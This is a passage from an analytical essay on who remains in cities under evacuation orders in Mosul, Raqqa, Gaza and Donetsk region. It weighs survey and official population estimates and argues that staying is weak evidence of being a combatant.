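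Many people were also hiding from IS, which would have marched them to the next front line. In al-Msherfa, 17 people in one house left the taps off because running water would have shown that someone was home. Other families gave their children cough syrup to keep them quiet. The leaflets had told everyone to stay indoors and away from the windows, and IS had banned mobile phones. As in Fallujah, the streets could look deserted from the air while families were indoors.

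Seeing nobody is good evidence that a house is empty only if observers usually notice the people inside. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that people are sheltering in a house near the front, and that observers never report people who aren't there. If observers miss people who are inside one time in ten, a report of nobody lowers that chance to 9 percent. If they miss them six times in ten, the chance is still 37.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the ways people in Mosul hid suggest that the second case is closer to the truth.

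But the observers in al-Jadida had also seen IS evict families. Those families had to sleep somewhere, so each eviction made it likelier that one of the remaining houses was crowded. Twelve days earlier, in another western district, IS had put 51 people on the ground floor of a house. UNAMI's sources said that Iraqi troops stopped fighting when they noticed the civilians, and the troops rescued 48 of them the next day. In al-Jadida nobody noticed the civilians, and planning went ahead as though there were none.

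If there had been no civilians in the al-Jadida sector, everyone there would have been a fighter. Adding only the people in that one house lowers the share of fighters to between 20 and 28 percent. The average household in western Mosul had six people, so an estimate of one family in the house would have been too low by a factor of at least 16.

Isler found the strike lawful because two snipers firing on soldiers were a military target, and he judged the choice of bomb by what the officer knew at the time. After Isler reported, Major General Joe Martin, the commander of the coalition's ground forces, said that the coalition took "every feasible measure" to protect civilians and that the best way to protect them was to defeat IS, according to CENTCOM, the US military command for the region.

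Amnesty urged the attackers to "assume the presence of civilians in every structure" when fighting IS. NGO Monitor's *Amnesty International from Gaza to Mosul* attacked the report, arguing that it would handcuff Western democracies in urban warfare. Assuming that civilians are present does put soldiers at risk. The snipers in al-Jadida were holding up an assault, and the CTS had already lost a large part of its force in the east. But an officer who assumes that a house is occupied may still attack it. The officer would have to weigh a houseful of people against two snipers, and would have a reason to look for a smaller weapon or another way to stop the snipers. According to Amnesty, the coalition briefly halted its air strikes after al-Jadida, and a confidential source said that it then switched to lighter bombs.

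### Raqqa

The coalition fought a similar battle in 2017 for Raqqa, an IS-held city in Syria, where Kurdish forces did much of the ground fighting. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (2022) reports that Amnesty and Airwars later collected the names of 1,000 civilian victims, verified 641 deaths on the ground and estimated the total at 1,600. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) treats 1,600 as the minimum number of civilians killed by the coalition's actions alone. One coalition bomb destroyed a five-storey block where families were sheltering in the basement, killing at least 32 people, 20 of them children. A week later, another strike killed 27 people in a nearby building, many of them relatives of the first victims.

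The Pentagon asked the research organisation RAND to find out what had gone wrong, and RAND reported its findings in *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts*. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots and aid workers, and read strike logs and casualty assessments, according to *Civilian Casualties*, a RAND article copied on the website of the Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently. They traced the deaths mainly to conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022).

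According to CNN's *US and coalition forces could have done more to decrease civilian harm* (2022), RAND also criticised the coalition for encircling Raqqa, which probably made it harder to open ways out for civilians. Being in the city was therefore weak evidence of loyalty to the enemy, as it was during the cordon at Fallujah.

The coalition also relied on air power to keep its ground force small, which lowered the risk to its soldiers and raised it for civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties*. A smaller ground force also has fewer people who can look inside a house, though in al-Jadida soldiers watched a house for days and still missed the crowd inside.

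RAND found that the US Defense Department had followed its own procedures, which go further than the law of war requires, and it did not accuse the coalition of breaking that law. John Kirby, the Pentagon's press secretary, told reporters, "No other military works as hard as we do to mitigate civilian harm," and acknowledged that American forces still caused it, as Lolita Baldor of the Associated Press reported. RAND's findings are compatible with the scale of the deaths, because an officer can complete every check on the civilians known to be in a building and still approve a strike on a building whose basement is full of people nobody has reported.

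## Who stayed in northern Gaza and Gaza City?

The Israeli army pressed residents to leave on a mass scale in October 2023, from October 2024, and in August and September 2025. Each time at least tens of thousands of people stayed, and nobody could count them properly. People who stayed in northern Gaza have mostly told reporters and researchers about obstacles such as a mother too frail to move or a truck they couldn't afford, rather than violence like that in Mosul, where Islamic State shot people who tried to leave.

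### The warning of 13 October 2023

Six days after Hamas and other armed groups attacked southern Israel, the Israeli army told about 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to move south of Wadi Gaza, a valley that cuts across the strip, within 24 hours. *No Place Under Heaven* (2025), a report by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, describes the message as the first mass evacuation order of the war. The army told Reuters that it was "a request" and that the aim was to minimise harm to civilians.

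Two weeks later, Israel estimated that some 350,000 people were still in the north, according to the Associated Press report *Hundreds of thousands of Palestinians in north Gaza defy Israeli evacuation orders* (Magdy and Shurafa, 2023). At least 700,000 had fled. By 10 November, the Israeli military put the number still there in the low hundreds of thousands, while Gaza's Hamas-run interior ministry said it was at least 900,000, according to a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics, based in the West Bank city of Ramallah, estimated that 807,000 people remained in the two northern governorates the following evening, in *807 thousand Palestinians still reside in Gaza and North Gaza Governorates* (2023). It put their pre-war population at 1.2 million.

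The estimates imply that between 29 and 75 percent of that population stayed. The different dates can't explain the gap, because people kept leaving between late October and mid-November, yet the two higher estimates are the later ones. The news reports give no method for the Israeli figure or the ministry's. The bureau combined data from phone companies and the telecoms ministry with two household surveys from 2023 and population projections. It was not neutral, and its release opens by condemning the Israeli bombardment. But dead phones would tend to make its count too low.

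B'Tselem reports that more than 400,000 people still lived in northern Gaza in October 2024, after twelve months of departures and deaths. Some had come back from the south, but unless more people had returned than had left or died, more than 350,000 must have been there in October 2023. The Israeli figure was therefore probably too low.

### Households that could not split up

Interviews from those weeks show how one person who can't travel may keep a whole family in place. Rawda Akkawy, 60, told the Financial Times that her daughter needed a caesarean section when the warning came. The family of 25 stayed in Gaza City. After the birth they moved closer to al-Shifa, the city's main hospital, because they believed Israel would not attack it or would at least warn them first. Akkawy had back and leg pain and said she wouldn't make the journey even if the attacks paused.

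Khedr al-Zanoun, a journalist with the Palestinian news agency Wafa, stayed because his elderly mother needed constant care. Aida Aboul Kheir, 50, would not leave a brother with a deep leg wound. If each person who is too old, ill or pregnant to travel keeps a relative at home, the remaining population will include many healthy adults who stayed for civilian reasons that sensors cannot detect. Zanoun worked at al-Shifa hospital by day and went home in the evenings. Israel said that Hamas had built a vast headquarters under the hospital, which Hamas denied, so an analyst who knew only Zanoun's movements would have seen him travel to a suspected enemy base every day.

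Others could have travelled but judged that it wasn't worth it. Mahmoud Shalabi, who worked for the British charity Medical Aid for Palestinians, stayed in the northern town of Beit Lahia with his family of ten. He told Magdy and Shurafa that it made no sense to leave home "to go and get killed in a tent in the south". Ekhlas Ahmed, who was eight months pregnant, obeyed the warning and went south, but returned to Gaza City after an Israeli air strike hit the house she was sharing with 14 relatives. UN monitors estimated that 30,000 people had gone back north by 26 October. These people had left when told to, so an army that took their presence in the north as a sign of loyalty to the enemy would be wrong about why they were there.

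The "accomplice" leaflets of 21 October applied to anyone who "chooses not to leave". "Chooses" poorly describes the situation of Akkawy's daughter or Aboul Kheir's brother. The army soon disowned the threat, but the AP was still reporting it as Israel's position on 26 October.

### Routes, exit windows and the claim of obstruction

According to Human Rights Watch's *Hopeless, Starving, and Besieged*, Israel argues that armed groups fight from among civilians, and that moving the civilians away lets the army attack fighters and tunnels with less harm to everyone else. The army named evacuation routes, opened exit windows of three or four hours in early November 2023, and later marked "safe corridors" on its maps. The windows worked for many people, and more than 50,000 left on foot during one week of them.

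Human Rights Watch interviewed 39 displaced people, compared their accounts with satellite images, videos and the army's messages, and concluded that the evacuation system as a whole had failed. It found that Israeli fire had hit people on the main road south, that the army had issued many of its instructions online during total communications blackouts, and that dozens of messages had gone out after the period for safe travel had begun. It also cited a UN inquiry's finding that the army had offered no help to people who couldn't leave because of age, illness or disability. All 39 interviewees had left their homes, so their accounts are better evidence of conditions on the roads than of why other people stayed.

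Israel has also blamed Hamas for keeping people in the north. On the day of the first warning, mosques broadcast messages telling residents to stay, and Hamas leaders urged people to ignore the army, according to a Reuters dispatch archived by Airwars. On 4 November, Israeli sources said armed groups had attacked troops who were trying to let people through, according to a UN update reposted by IMEMC, a Palestinian news site. Such an attack would have made leaving more dangerous, though this account comes from one side in the war.

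These two reports describe appeals to stay, but nothing like the shootings in Mosul. The people who told the AP and the Financial Times why they had stayed did not mention fighters stopping them, though someone living under Hamas might well keep quiet about that. But 700,000 people got out within two weeks, so any physical obstruction can't have been very effective. Some families may still have stayed because they believed the broadcast appeals.

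### The siege of the far north, from October 2024

On 6 October 2024 the Israeli army began a new ground offensive in Gaza's northernmost towns, Beit Lahiya, Beit Hanoun and Jabalia, and told residents there and in Gaza City to go south. Former senior officers had proposed moving all civilians out of the north within a week and then blockading the area, letting in no food, fuel or water. Israel never formally adopted this proposal, known as the Generals' Plan, but B'Tselem argues that it shaped what the army did.

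About 200,000 people were living in the far north when the siege began, according to The Intercept's *What's Left?* (2024). By mid-November, between 100,000 and 130,000 had left, according to *Humanitarian Situation Update #237* (2024) from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. A month later, OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #245* (2024) put the number still there at 65,000 to 75,000, about a third of the pre-siege population.

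These figures are consistent, since 200,000 minus 130,000 is 70,000, but that is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Israel had denied or impeded every UN attempt to bring food and medical teams into the besieged area in the first part of November, so the UN had little chance to count anyone there. According to Oxfam's *Just twelve aid trucks of food and water*, it was impossible to know the exact numbers. In early December, aid organisations were taking calls from vulnerable people trapped in their homes.

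The Intercept interviewed several families about these weeks. One was the family of Hamza, a young man from Jabalia, whose 88-year-old grandfather, Atiyya, was ill, malnourished and unable to move. The family had nowhere else to go, and by the time the tanks were close they could not carry him out. Atiyya died on the night of 7 October, during heavy bombing, and the family buried him under the stairs. They decided to leave the next day, one at a time, so that a single strike wouldn't kill them all. Hamza got through first, and the fighting then trapped the others for several days.

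Amal Almasri had given birth a few days before soldiers surrounded the school where her family was sheltering. She told The Intercept that the troops sent the women and children away and kept her husband and about 30 other men, tied up and blindfolded. He later reached Gaza City with a gunshot wound in the leg. Hussam Abu Safiya, the director of Kamal Adwan Hospital, stayed because he refused to leave his patients, and an Israeli bombing injured him there.

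Yehya Qasem is the hardest to classify. His mother, sisters and disabled brother moved to Gaza City as the bombing grew stronger, but Qasem, who was 28, chose to stay in Jabalia. A healthy man of military age who sends his family away and stays in a besieged town fits the profile soldiers expect of a fighter. But many men do the same to guard a house, as some did in Fallujah, and Qasem was giving interviews to an American news site at the time.

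The only indication of who remained at the very end comes from Beit Hanoun. On 22 December, after the army dropped leaflets, about 350 people left the town, and OCHA reported that most were women and children. This is evidence against the idea that only fighters stay through eleven weeks of siege. It is weaker evidence of how many men had stayed, because soldiers reportedly separated men from their families at a checkpoint, and detained men aren't counted among the arrivals.

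### Plans to leave, August 2025

During a ceasefire in early 2025, about half a million people went back to northern Gaza. By late August, roughly a million people were living in and around Gaza City, according to the UN. Israel announced in early August that it would take the city, and its offensive began on 20 August.

The Site Management Cluster brings together the aid agencies that work in Gaza's displacement sites. On 19 and 20 August, its partners surveyed 99 households and 51 key informants, people chosen for their knowledge of a community, about people's plans. Fifty-three percent were ready to leave if an official order covered their block, and 14 percent were not planning to leave.

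The surveyors found respondents by snowball sampling, in which each person interviewed suggests others. This is often the only practical method in a war, but it over-represents people with many contacts and misses those who are cut off, including old people living alone. Even a random sample of 99 households would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the 53 percent, and nobody can calculate the margin for a snowball sample. The 14 percent represents at most about 20 respondents.

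In a statement on 3 September, the Site Management Cluster (2025) said many households could not move because of the cost, the difficulty of moving elderly and disabled people, and the lack of anywhere safe to go.

The survey recorded people's intentions, which they did not necessarily follow after the army ordered everyone in Gaza City to leave on 9 September. Hassan, a 49-year-old doctor, told Human Rights Watch that his first reaction to the 2023 order was "I'm not leaving", but he left once bombs began destroying the houses around him. In September 2025, Dima Abuaita, a mother in Gaza City, had packed her family's things and put them by the door, but after more than a week of searching she still couldn't find transport she could afford, according to Hussaini's (2025) report for Middle East Eye, *Unwilling and unable*.

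### How many were left in Gaza City?

Estimates of how many people left Gaza City appeared every few days in September, mostly from the two sides in the war. The Israeli military's estimates are in L'Orient Today's *Israel military says around 480,000 Palestinians have fled Gaza City* (2025), Al-Monitor's *Israel army says 700,000 Palestinians fled south Gaza City* (2025) and The Jerusalem Post (2025). Estimates from Gaza's Hamas-run authorities are in The Express Tribune (2025) and Saudi Gazette's *Israel accused of forcibly displacing 270,000 Palestinians from Gaza* (2025). The UN's last estimate before the 10 October ceasefire is in OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #329* (2025).

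| Date in 2025 | Estimate by | Left | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11 September | Hamas-run government (The Express Tribune) | not given | 1.3 million, including the rest of the north |
| 19 September | Israeli military (L'Orient Today) | about 480,000 | not given |
| 20 September | Hamas-run media office (Saudi Gazette) | about 270,000, of whom 22,000 came back | more than 900,000, including the rest of the north |
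| 25 September | Israeli military (Al-Monitor) | 700,000 | not given |
| 25 September | UN (Al-Monitor) | 388,400 movements | not given |
| Early October | Israeli military (The Jerusalem Post) | about 900,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Early October | UN (OCHA) | not given | "a couple of hundred thousand" in the north |

On 19 and 20 September, the two sides' estimates of how many people had left differed by 210,000. They also disagreed about how many had been there originally, as the Americans had in Fallujah. The Jerusalem Post reported that the military had no precise method for counting.

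By early October the military and the UN roughly agreed that about 100,000 to 200,000 people remained, or 10 to 20 percent if a million had lived there. That is the best estimate available, although the UN may have taken the military's figures into account. It is hard to reconcile with the UN's own monitoring, in which aid workers had recorded a little over 400,000 movements from north to south by the start of October. That would leave about 600,000 people in a city of a million.

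The monitoring probably missed a lot of people. Site Management Cluster's *Population Movement Monitoring Monthly Update* (2025) explains that observers at four points on the roads worked from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so they did not see anyone who travelled later. But they counted journeys, so someone who went back and fled again could be counted twice. For the military's figure of 900,000 to be right, the observers would have to have missed more journeys than they recorded.

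The 14 percent in the August survey who weren't planning to leave falls within the range of 10 to 20 percent. This doesn't confirm the range, because some people who planned to stay probably left, and some who planned to leave, like Abuaita, couldn't.

### The cost of going south

Key informants told the cluster in September that transport cost between 2,723 and 3,631 US dollars. Abuaita was quoted about 1,500 dollars to move her belongings, but she also needed 600 dollars for a tent and monthly rent for the land under it. Many families left their possessions behind and walked 12 or 13 kilometres. Seven of the 16 displaced people interviewed for Amnesty International's *Catastrophic wave of mass displacement under inhumane conditions* had walked about 20 kilometres.

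Most people could not afford these sums. *Gaza, two years on* (2025) reports a phone survey of 86 households in Gaza City in the second half of September, in which 73 percent were in debt. In about one household in three, someone over the age of five had recently been too sick to eat or drink for at least a day. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and it included only people with a working phone, so it may have missed the worst-off households.

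Families that couldn't walk together or pay for everyone to travel sometimes split up. Mirvat, 46, who had chronic leg pain, took two days to walk south and left behind her 25-year-old daughter, who had cancer and could not make the journey. Weam obeyed the evacuation order but left her two children, aged seven and five, with their grandmother in a damaged house in Gaza City until she could find shelter in the south.

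Hala Rohme had never left Gaza City during the war and did not intend to. When the bombing came close, she moved from her neighbourhood to her in-laws' home in the Old City. She told Hussaini that people who went south would "never be able to return", a fear that many Palestinians trace to 1948, when 750,000 of them lost their homes for good during the creation of Israel. She also thought the south was just as deadly. The Centre for Information Resilience's *No safe ground* verified 44 incidents between January and July 2025, including strikes on camps, inside al-Mawasi, the coastal area to which the army was directing people.

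A relative of Rohme's stayed alone in his house after his wife took the children to another area. The army was sending old armoured vehicles full of explosives into the city and detonating them remotely. One exploded nearby, and the house collapsed on him and killed him.

### What satellites could see

The firmest numbers from the offensive are for tent sites. *Analysis of Makeshift Sites Population Movement During the Gaza City Offensive* (2025) compares satellite images from 22 August, 15 September and 5 October. It estimates the number of shelters at each site by dividing the area they covered by the average shelter size, then multiplies that number by the median number of occupants per shelter. By 5 October, the estimated population of these sites in Gaza City had fallen by about 95 percent, or some 134,000 people.

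The fall of 134,000, or 95 percent, covers only people living in the sites. They had numbered about 140,000, roughly one in seven of the city's million people, so the figure doesn't show that the city was 95 percent empty. The images can't show who is inside a building, and the method leaves out single tents and groups of fewer than five. A family that took down its tent and moved into a ruined flat in the next street would count as gone.

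Sites further south gained about 159,000 people in the same period, more than the northern sites had lost, so the analysts inferred that many people had also left buildings in the north. The satellite images support the view that a very large number of people went south, but they don't show how many stayed indoors. In early October the cluster estimated that more than 31,000 people were sheltering in 49 informal settlements and collective centres, such as schools, in Gaza City. If about 200,000 people were still in the north, most were elsewhere, presumably in houses and flats.

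### "Terrorists and terror supporters"

On the morning of 1 October 2025 the Israeli army announced that it would close the coastal road to northbound traffic at noon. People could still go south, but according to Amnesty the closure held up the few vehicles coming north to collect families and their belongings. Hours later the defence minister, Israel Katz, called this the last opportunity for residents to get out and leave Hamas isolated in the city. "Those who stay in Gaza [city] will be terrorists and terror supporters," he wrote, in Amnesty's translation. He added that everyone leaving would have to pass through army screening checkpoints, Zitun reported in *Katz*, on the Israeli news site Ynet.

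If civilian men had heard what happened to men at the school where Almasri had sheltered, the checkpoints gave them a reason to stay that had nothing to do with Hamas. Katz's phrase also groups Hamas's supporters with its fighters, although a person who supports Hamas without fighting for it is still a civilian under the law. His post shows that the assumption behind the 2023 leaflet was still in use at the top of the defence ministry two years later, though it doesn't establish what orders soldiers had.

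By then, most of the people who remained couldn't leave. Aid workers recorded about 6,700 movements on the day of Katz's statement and fewer than 200 a day by 6 October. The World Food Programme reported that the people still in Gaza City either could not afford the journey or were too vulnerable to make it. The cluster's partners reported that those who stayed also included people with disabling injuries and people who saw nowhere else to shelter. On 8 October OCHA's *Gaza* (2025) reported that insecurity was preventing many from leaving.

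None of the counts separated fighters from civilians. As an illustration, 10,000 fighters would have been 10 percent of the city's remaining population at the bottom of the Israeli military's range, 5 percent at the top, and under 2 percent if 600,000 people were still there. Everyone who remained could have been a fighter only if Hamas had at least 100,000 fighters in Gaza City alone.

The army also knew who some of the people were. Shireen, one of the women Amnesty interviewed, had stayed with her family in al-Shati refugee camp despite the leaflets because every place they asked about in the south was full. On 15 September, someone from the Israeli military phoned, addressed them by name and ordered them out. They told the caller they had nowhere to go, then spent everything they had on transport and left. They had been sleeping in the open since.

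## Who stays near the front line in Ukraine?

In eastern Ukraine, civilians get their evacuation orders from their own government, which is defending their towns against Russia. People who stay are disobeying the side whose soldiers protect them, so staying is poor evidence that they fight for that side. Aid agencies can also reach far more people there than they could in Gaza City or Mosul. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and its partners surveyed more than 13,000 households across the country.

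### Mandatory evacuation in Donetsk region

Police in Ukraine seldom remove people from their homes under an evacuation order. In mid-2024 the authorities forced only children to leave, according to *Rapid Assessment of Support for the Evacuation of Older People* (2024) by HelpAge, a charity for older people. Police teams known as "white angels" drive people to assembly points, and rescue services and volunteers also provide transport. Most people leave by their own means. The share was 72 percent in a February 2026 report on front-line areas by the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, according to IMPACT Initiatives' *Profiles and vulnerabilities of people displaced through their own means* (2026).

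A law that took effect in March 2026 lets officials order mandatory evacuation specifically for people who can't protect themselves because of their age or health. IMPACT Initiatives, a research organisation in Geneva, also reports UNHCR's objection that the law was ambiguous and could lead to coercion.

On 24 November 2026 Vadym Filashkin, head of the Donetsk regional military administration, ordered the forced evacuation of children, with their parents or guardians, from the last two communities where it did not yet apply. Forced evacuation of children now applies in all of the region that Ukraine still holds, according to h.ua's *На Донеччині оголосили примусову евакуацію всіх дітей з підконтрольної частини області* (2026).

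The government-held part of Donetsk region has emptied quickly. About 199,000 civilians lived there on 5 November 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Less than one-third of vulnerable Donetsk region residents agree to evacuate*. By 31 August 2026 nearly 93,000 remained, including 4,804 children, according to DonPress' *Ситуация с эвакуацией в Донецкой области* (2026). By 24 November there were about 50,800, including 1,134 children, Vadym Filashkin, head of the regional military administration, said in the Укрінформ interview *Вадим Філашкін, начальник Донецької ОВА* (2026). More than 42,000 of the 50,800 were in areas of active fighting.

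In those twelve weeks the number of children fell by 76 percent and the number of adults by 44 percent. About 2 percent of the civilians still there in late November were children. Drone footage of a town in Donetsk region might show no children, as in southern Fallujah, even though thousands of adult civilians remain.

The most dangerous places are not emptying fastest. By 27 October, about 3,500 people had left the Kramatorsk community (the town and its surrounding villages) that month, or about one in nine, and 26,500 remained, according to figures from a regional official in Костенко (2026), *На Донеччині дотепер проживає понад 67 тисяч людей*. In the same period, about one in four people left Oleksandrivka, which is outside the areas of active fighting, and nearly half left Novodonetske. Only a few people were still getting out of Druzhkivka, where about 1,300 remained. A month later,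 1,200 were still there, according to Regionews.UA's *На Донеччині майже припинилася евакуація з Дружківської громади* (2026).

Some people stay because the road out is dangerous. Filashkin said that Russian drones had hit evacuation vehicles, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières has stopped going into Kramatorsk and neighbouring Sloviansk. IMPACT Initiatives reports that in a survey by CIVIC (2026), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, 9 percent of people in dangerous areas wanted to leave but no longer could. So when few people leave late in a battle, those who remain may be unable to get out rather than determined to stay.

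### Who says they would refuse to leave?

UNHCR's April 2026 brief, *Protecting Older People in Times of War & Displacement*, combines two 2025 surveys of 8,119 households. Interviewers asked people whether they would leave if security got worse. The table gives their answers in percent.

| Answer | Everyone | Over 60 | Under 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leave | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Would not leave | 19 | 25 | 14 |
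| Undecided | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Preferred not to answer | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The people who would not leave were on average 60 years old and lived in households of 1.9 people, compared with 53 years old and 2.4 people for those who would leave. Among people over 60 with a chronic illness, a disability or nobody to support them, 27 percent would stay.

UNHCR also asked whether people could leave. Sixty percent of the over-60s could leave on their own, and 19 percent had relatives or neighbours who would help. Another 14 percent needed help but didn't know who could provide it, and 6 percent didn't think they could leave at all. UNHCR combines the last two groups when it reports that 20 percent of older people could not evacuate.

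The 20 percent who couldn't leave are separate from the 25 percent who wouldn't. UNHCR's *Protection Survey #3* (2026), which adds a third round of interviews to the first two, reports ability to leave only for people who meant to leave or were undecided. Among over-60s, 24 percent would refuse to go, and 22 percent of the willing and undecided would be unable to. Together, about 39 percent of all over-60s would probably still be there if nobody came for them, compared with 23 percent of people under 60.

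In the April brief, the most common reasons people gave for not leaving were that they had nowhere else to go (29 percent) or would have nothing left if they went (26 percent). Next came lack of money (14 percent), age (13 percent) and poor health (10 percent). Fewer feared a poor reception elsewhere (7 percent) or had work where they lived (6 percent). Only 3 percent worried about not being able to return, the fear that kept Hala Rohme in Gaza City. Olena, who is 88 and lives in Kherson, told UNHCR that she wanted to "stay in my home and die here".

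Someone staying to help the army would be unlikely to tell an aid worker, so these answers can't rule that out, but they do fit what local officials hear. In November 2025, social workers in Donetsk region knew of 1,141 people with limited mobility who lived alone. Only 306 of them were willing to leave, and only if the situation got much worse. An official told Ukrinform that some residents were waiting to see whether their radiators would work when the heating season began.

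Residents mostly know they are in danger. A Ukrainian survey reported in *Spotlight on Ukraine 2*, by the Berlin research centre ZOiS, found that people who had evacuated rated the risk of death or injury higher than those who had stayed. People who had stayed worried more about losing their houses, and both groups rated the risk of violence or robbery about the same. ZOiS concludes that perception of risk was not a significant factor in whether people left.

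### How well do the surveys describe the front line?

UNHCR's surveys are large, but few respondents live near the fighting. Of the older respondents in the April brief, 83 percent had already fled their homes once, so they were saying what they would do if they had to move again. People who have fled before may find that easier, or may be too tired to do it again. Only 22 percent of all respondents lived within 30 kilometres of the front. Interviewers did not work in areas of active fighting, where most of the remaining residents of Donetsk region now live.

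It is also unclear who answered the question about leaving. IMPACT Initiatives interprets the 19 percent who would stay as a share of people within 30 kilometres of the front. UNHCR's brief labels the figure "overall", but mentions it directly after the number of people living in that zone. If only those people answered, the figure is based on about 1,800 households rather than 8,119, and represents people near the front much better. Either way, UNHCR mostly interviewed people who receive humanitarian aid, and many of the interviewers worked for aid organisations.

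The share of people who planned to leave fell from 51 percent in the first round of interviews to 40 percent in the second, and was still 40 percent in the third, held in March and April 2026, a year after the first. UNHCR describes this as growing reluctance to evacuate. But the share who firmly refused also fell slightly, from 19 to 16 percent, while the undecided rose from 25 to 39 percent. An offer of transport or housing might still persuade the undecided.

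Changes in the sample explain at most some of this. The average age of respondents was 52 in the first round, 56 in the second and 49 in the third. Older people are less willing to leave, so the older sample in the second round may account for part of the initial fall. The younger sample in the third round should have raised willingness again, but it did not rise. UNHCR also changed the questionnaire and the sampling for the third round, and warns readers to bear this in mind when comparing rounds.

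The reasons for staying also changed. In the third round, 38 percent of those who would stay feared losing everything, a larger share than in either earlier round, while 18 percent said they had nowhere to go. More shelter beds would address the less common of these two reasons.

### Who lives near the front now?

Local officials' counts are a better guide to who is actually there, though officials don't explain how they make them. In late September 2026, 37,141 older people and 1,256 people with limited mobility were still in the government-held part of Donetsk region, according to DonPress' *Из Донецкой области хотят эвакуировать всех маломобильных и пожилых людей* (2026). The total population fell from nearly 93,000 at the end of August to about 67,600 in late October, so older people were between 40 and 55 percent of the civilians there. They are about a quarter of the population in Ukraine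 as a whole, according to HelpAge International's *Every year it gets harder to hold on* (2025).

HelpAge's 2024 study put older people at only 20 to 25 percent of the population within 25 kilometres of the front. It also quoted people working there who thought the share might be as high as 50 percent. HelpAge called their evidence anecdotal, but the later count in Donetsk region is closer to their figure than to the lower estimate. Both figures may have been right in 2024, since the 25-kilometre band included places that few people had left yet.

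REACH, part of IMPACT Initiatives, interviewed 3,066 households by phone in January and February 2026 for *Key Findings from Prioritised Frontline Oblasts* (2026). In Donetsk region, 60 percent of households named pensions as a main source of income and 37 percent named wages. In Dnipropetrovsk region, which is further from the worst fighting, 46 percent named pensions and 58 percent named wages. Households in Donetsk region had the lowest incomes of any front-line region in the survey, and 39 percent of them had less than the cost of a basic food basket. The margin of error is nine percentage points. Like the phone survey in Gaza City, this one missed people without a working phone, many of whom are probably old.

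In Donetsk region, 23 percent of households lived partly on state benefits for displaced people, so they had presumably fled from somewhere else and stopped there. Others have come back, and by March 2026 IOM had counted more than 1.5 million returns to front-line areas, according to IMPACT Initiatives. An earlier study by REACH found that people returning to within 30 kilometres of the front mostly wanted to rejoin their families. The people remaining in a Ukrainian town therefore include some who once obeyed an evacuation order and some who never lived there before the war.

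Older people often leave late. They made up nearly 30 percent of the people evacuated in the first three months of 2025, according to ReliefWeb's *Protection of older persons, including those with disabilities* (2025). By that November, 46 percent of the people passing through transit sites were older or had limited mobility, which UNHCR's Federico Sersale called a new development in an interview with Blagonravova for *Fleeing the frontline in Ukraine*. The figures are not quite comparable, because the later one includes younger people with limited mobility, but they suggest that younger people left first.

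HelpAge's study describes a couple from Vovchansk, in Kharkiv region. Ivan, 62, needed constant care after a stroke. His wife, Svitlana, 60, was in hospital with wounds from shelling and slipped out to fetch him. They escaped in the car of a volunteer who happened to be passing. Of the older people HelpAge interviewed in shared accommodation, 35 percent had not known that evacuation services existed. Because these people had managed to leave, the share among those still at home may well be higher.

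### Older people among the dead

Almost half of the civilians killed in front-line communities in 2025 were over 60, according to UNHCR's April brief, and so were over a third of those injured. As in southern Lebanon, older people's share of deaths would match their share of residents only if older and younger people ran the same risk of being killed.

Older and younger residents probably don't face the same risk of being killed. UNHCR's *Life at the front line* (2025) describes Zoia, a 71-year-old from a village near Pokrovsk, who couldn't reach the shelter in time during an attack because of her knees and waited outside under a canopy until her daughter helped her down. But younger people may spend more time on the roads, where drones target vehicles. If older people made up half of the deaths, they would be a third of the residents if they were twice as likely to be killed as younger people,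 and two thirds if they were half as likely.

Older people had up to twice as many deaths per injury as younger people, perhaps because they survive wounds less often. Lower survival alone would raise their share of deaths above their share of residents. These figures are still not enough to estimate how many older people live near the front, because nobody knows how often each group comes under fire.

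### Were the last residents of Chasiv Yar and Kurakhove different?

One report from the front contradicts the general pattern. In late 2024 Nazar Voloshyn, a spokesman for the Ukrainian army's Khortytsia command, estimated that 302 people remained in Chasiv Yar and 625 in Kurakhove, two towns in Donetsk region. According to Bukvy's *Over 900 residents in Chasiv Yar and Kurakhove refuse evacuation*, none of them were children or elderly. Voloshyn complained that civilians got in the way of military operations.

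Voloshyn, an army spokesman, gave his estimate on television without explaining how anyone had counted the people living in cellars, so it is not strong evidence of their ages. Soldiers might also overlook an old woman who never goes outdoors. The following July, UNHCR wrote that most of the more than 26,000 people in the region's areas of active fighting were older people. Those areas are much larger than the two towns, so both statements could be true.

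The very last residents might be younger. Without running water, electricity or shops, people have to carry water and chop wood. Those who depend on others may die, or agree to leave when their helpers do, while a healthy 45-year-old can hold out. Men may also meet army recruiters on the way out, and people working with evacuees told IMPACT Initiatives that this made some men put off leaving. A man of fighting age alone in a ruined town may therefore be a civilian avoiding military service.

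Evidence from elsewhere points the other way, since most of the 350 or so people who left Beit Hanoun, in northern Gaza, after eleven weeks of siege were women and children. An age breakdown of the 1,200 people still in Druzhkivka would be the best current test, but nobody has published one. Until someone does, the evidence from Chasiv Yar and Kurakhove is a reason not to assume that the people who stay longest are similar to those who said they would stay.

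Even a reliable age breakdown would describe only the civilians, because the counts in Ukraine leave out soldiers, who move into a town as residents leave. In late October 2026, 340 civilians remained in the Kostiantynivka community and 26,500 in the Kramatorsk community. If each also had 1,000 soldiers, a hypothetical number, soldiers would be 75 percent of the people in Kostiantynivka and 4 percent in Kramatorsk. An army that used one community's percentage as the base rate for the other would be wrong by a factor of about twenty, although both are in the same region and under the same government's evacuation orders.

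## Why do people stay, and are they the same people everywhere?

Most of the people who estimated how many civilians were left in Fallujah, Gaza City or Kostiantynivka worked under fire or for one side in the war. People also leave towns after official warnings of hurricanes and wildfires, and there researchers can question both those who left and those who stayed. Any pattern they find among those who stayed must have a civilian explanation, because there are no enemy fighters in these towns.

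### Who stays for a hurricane?

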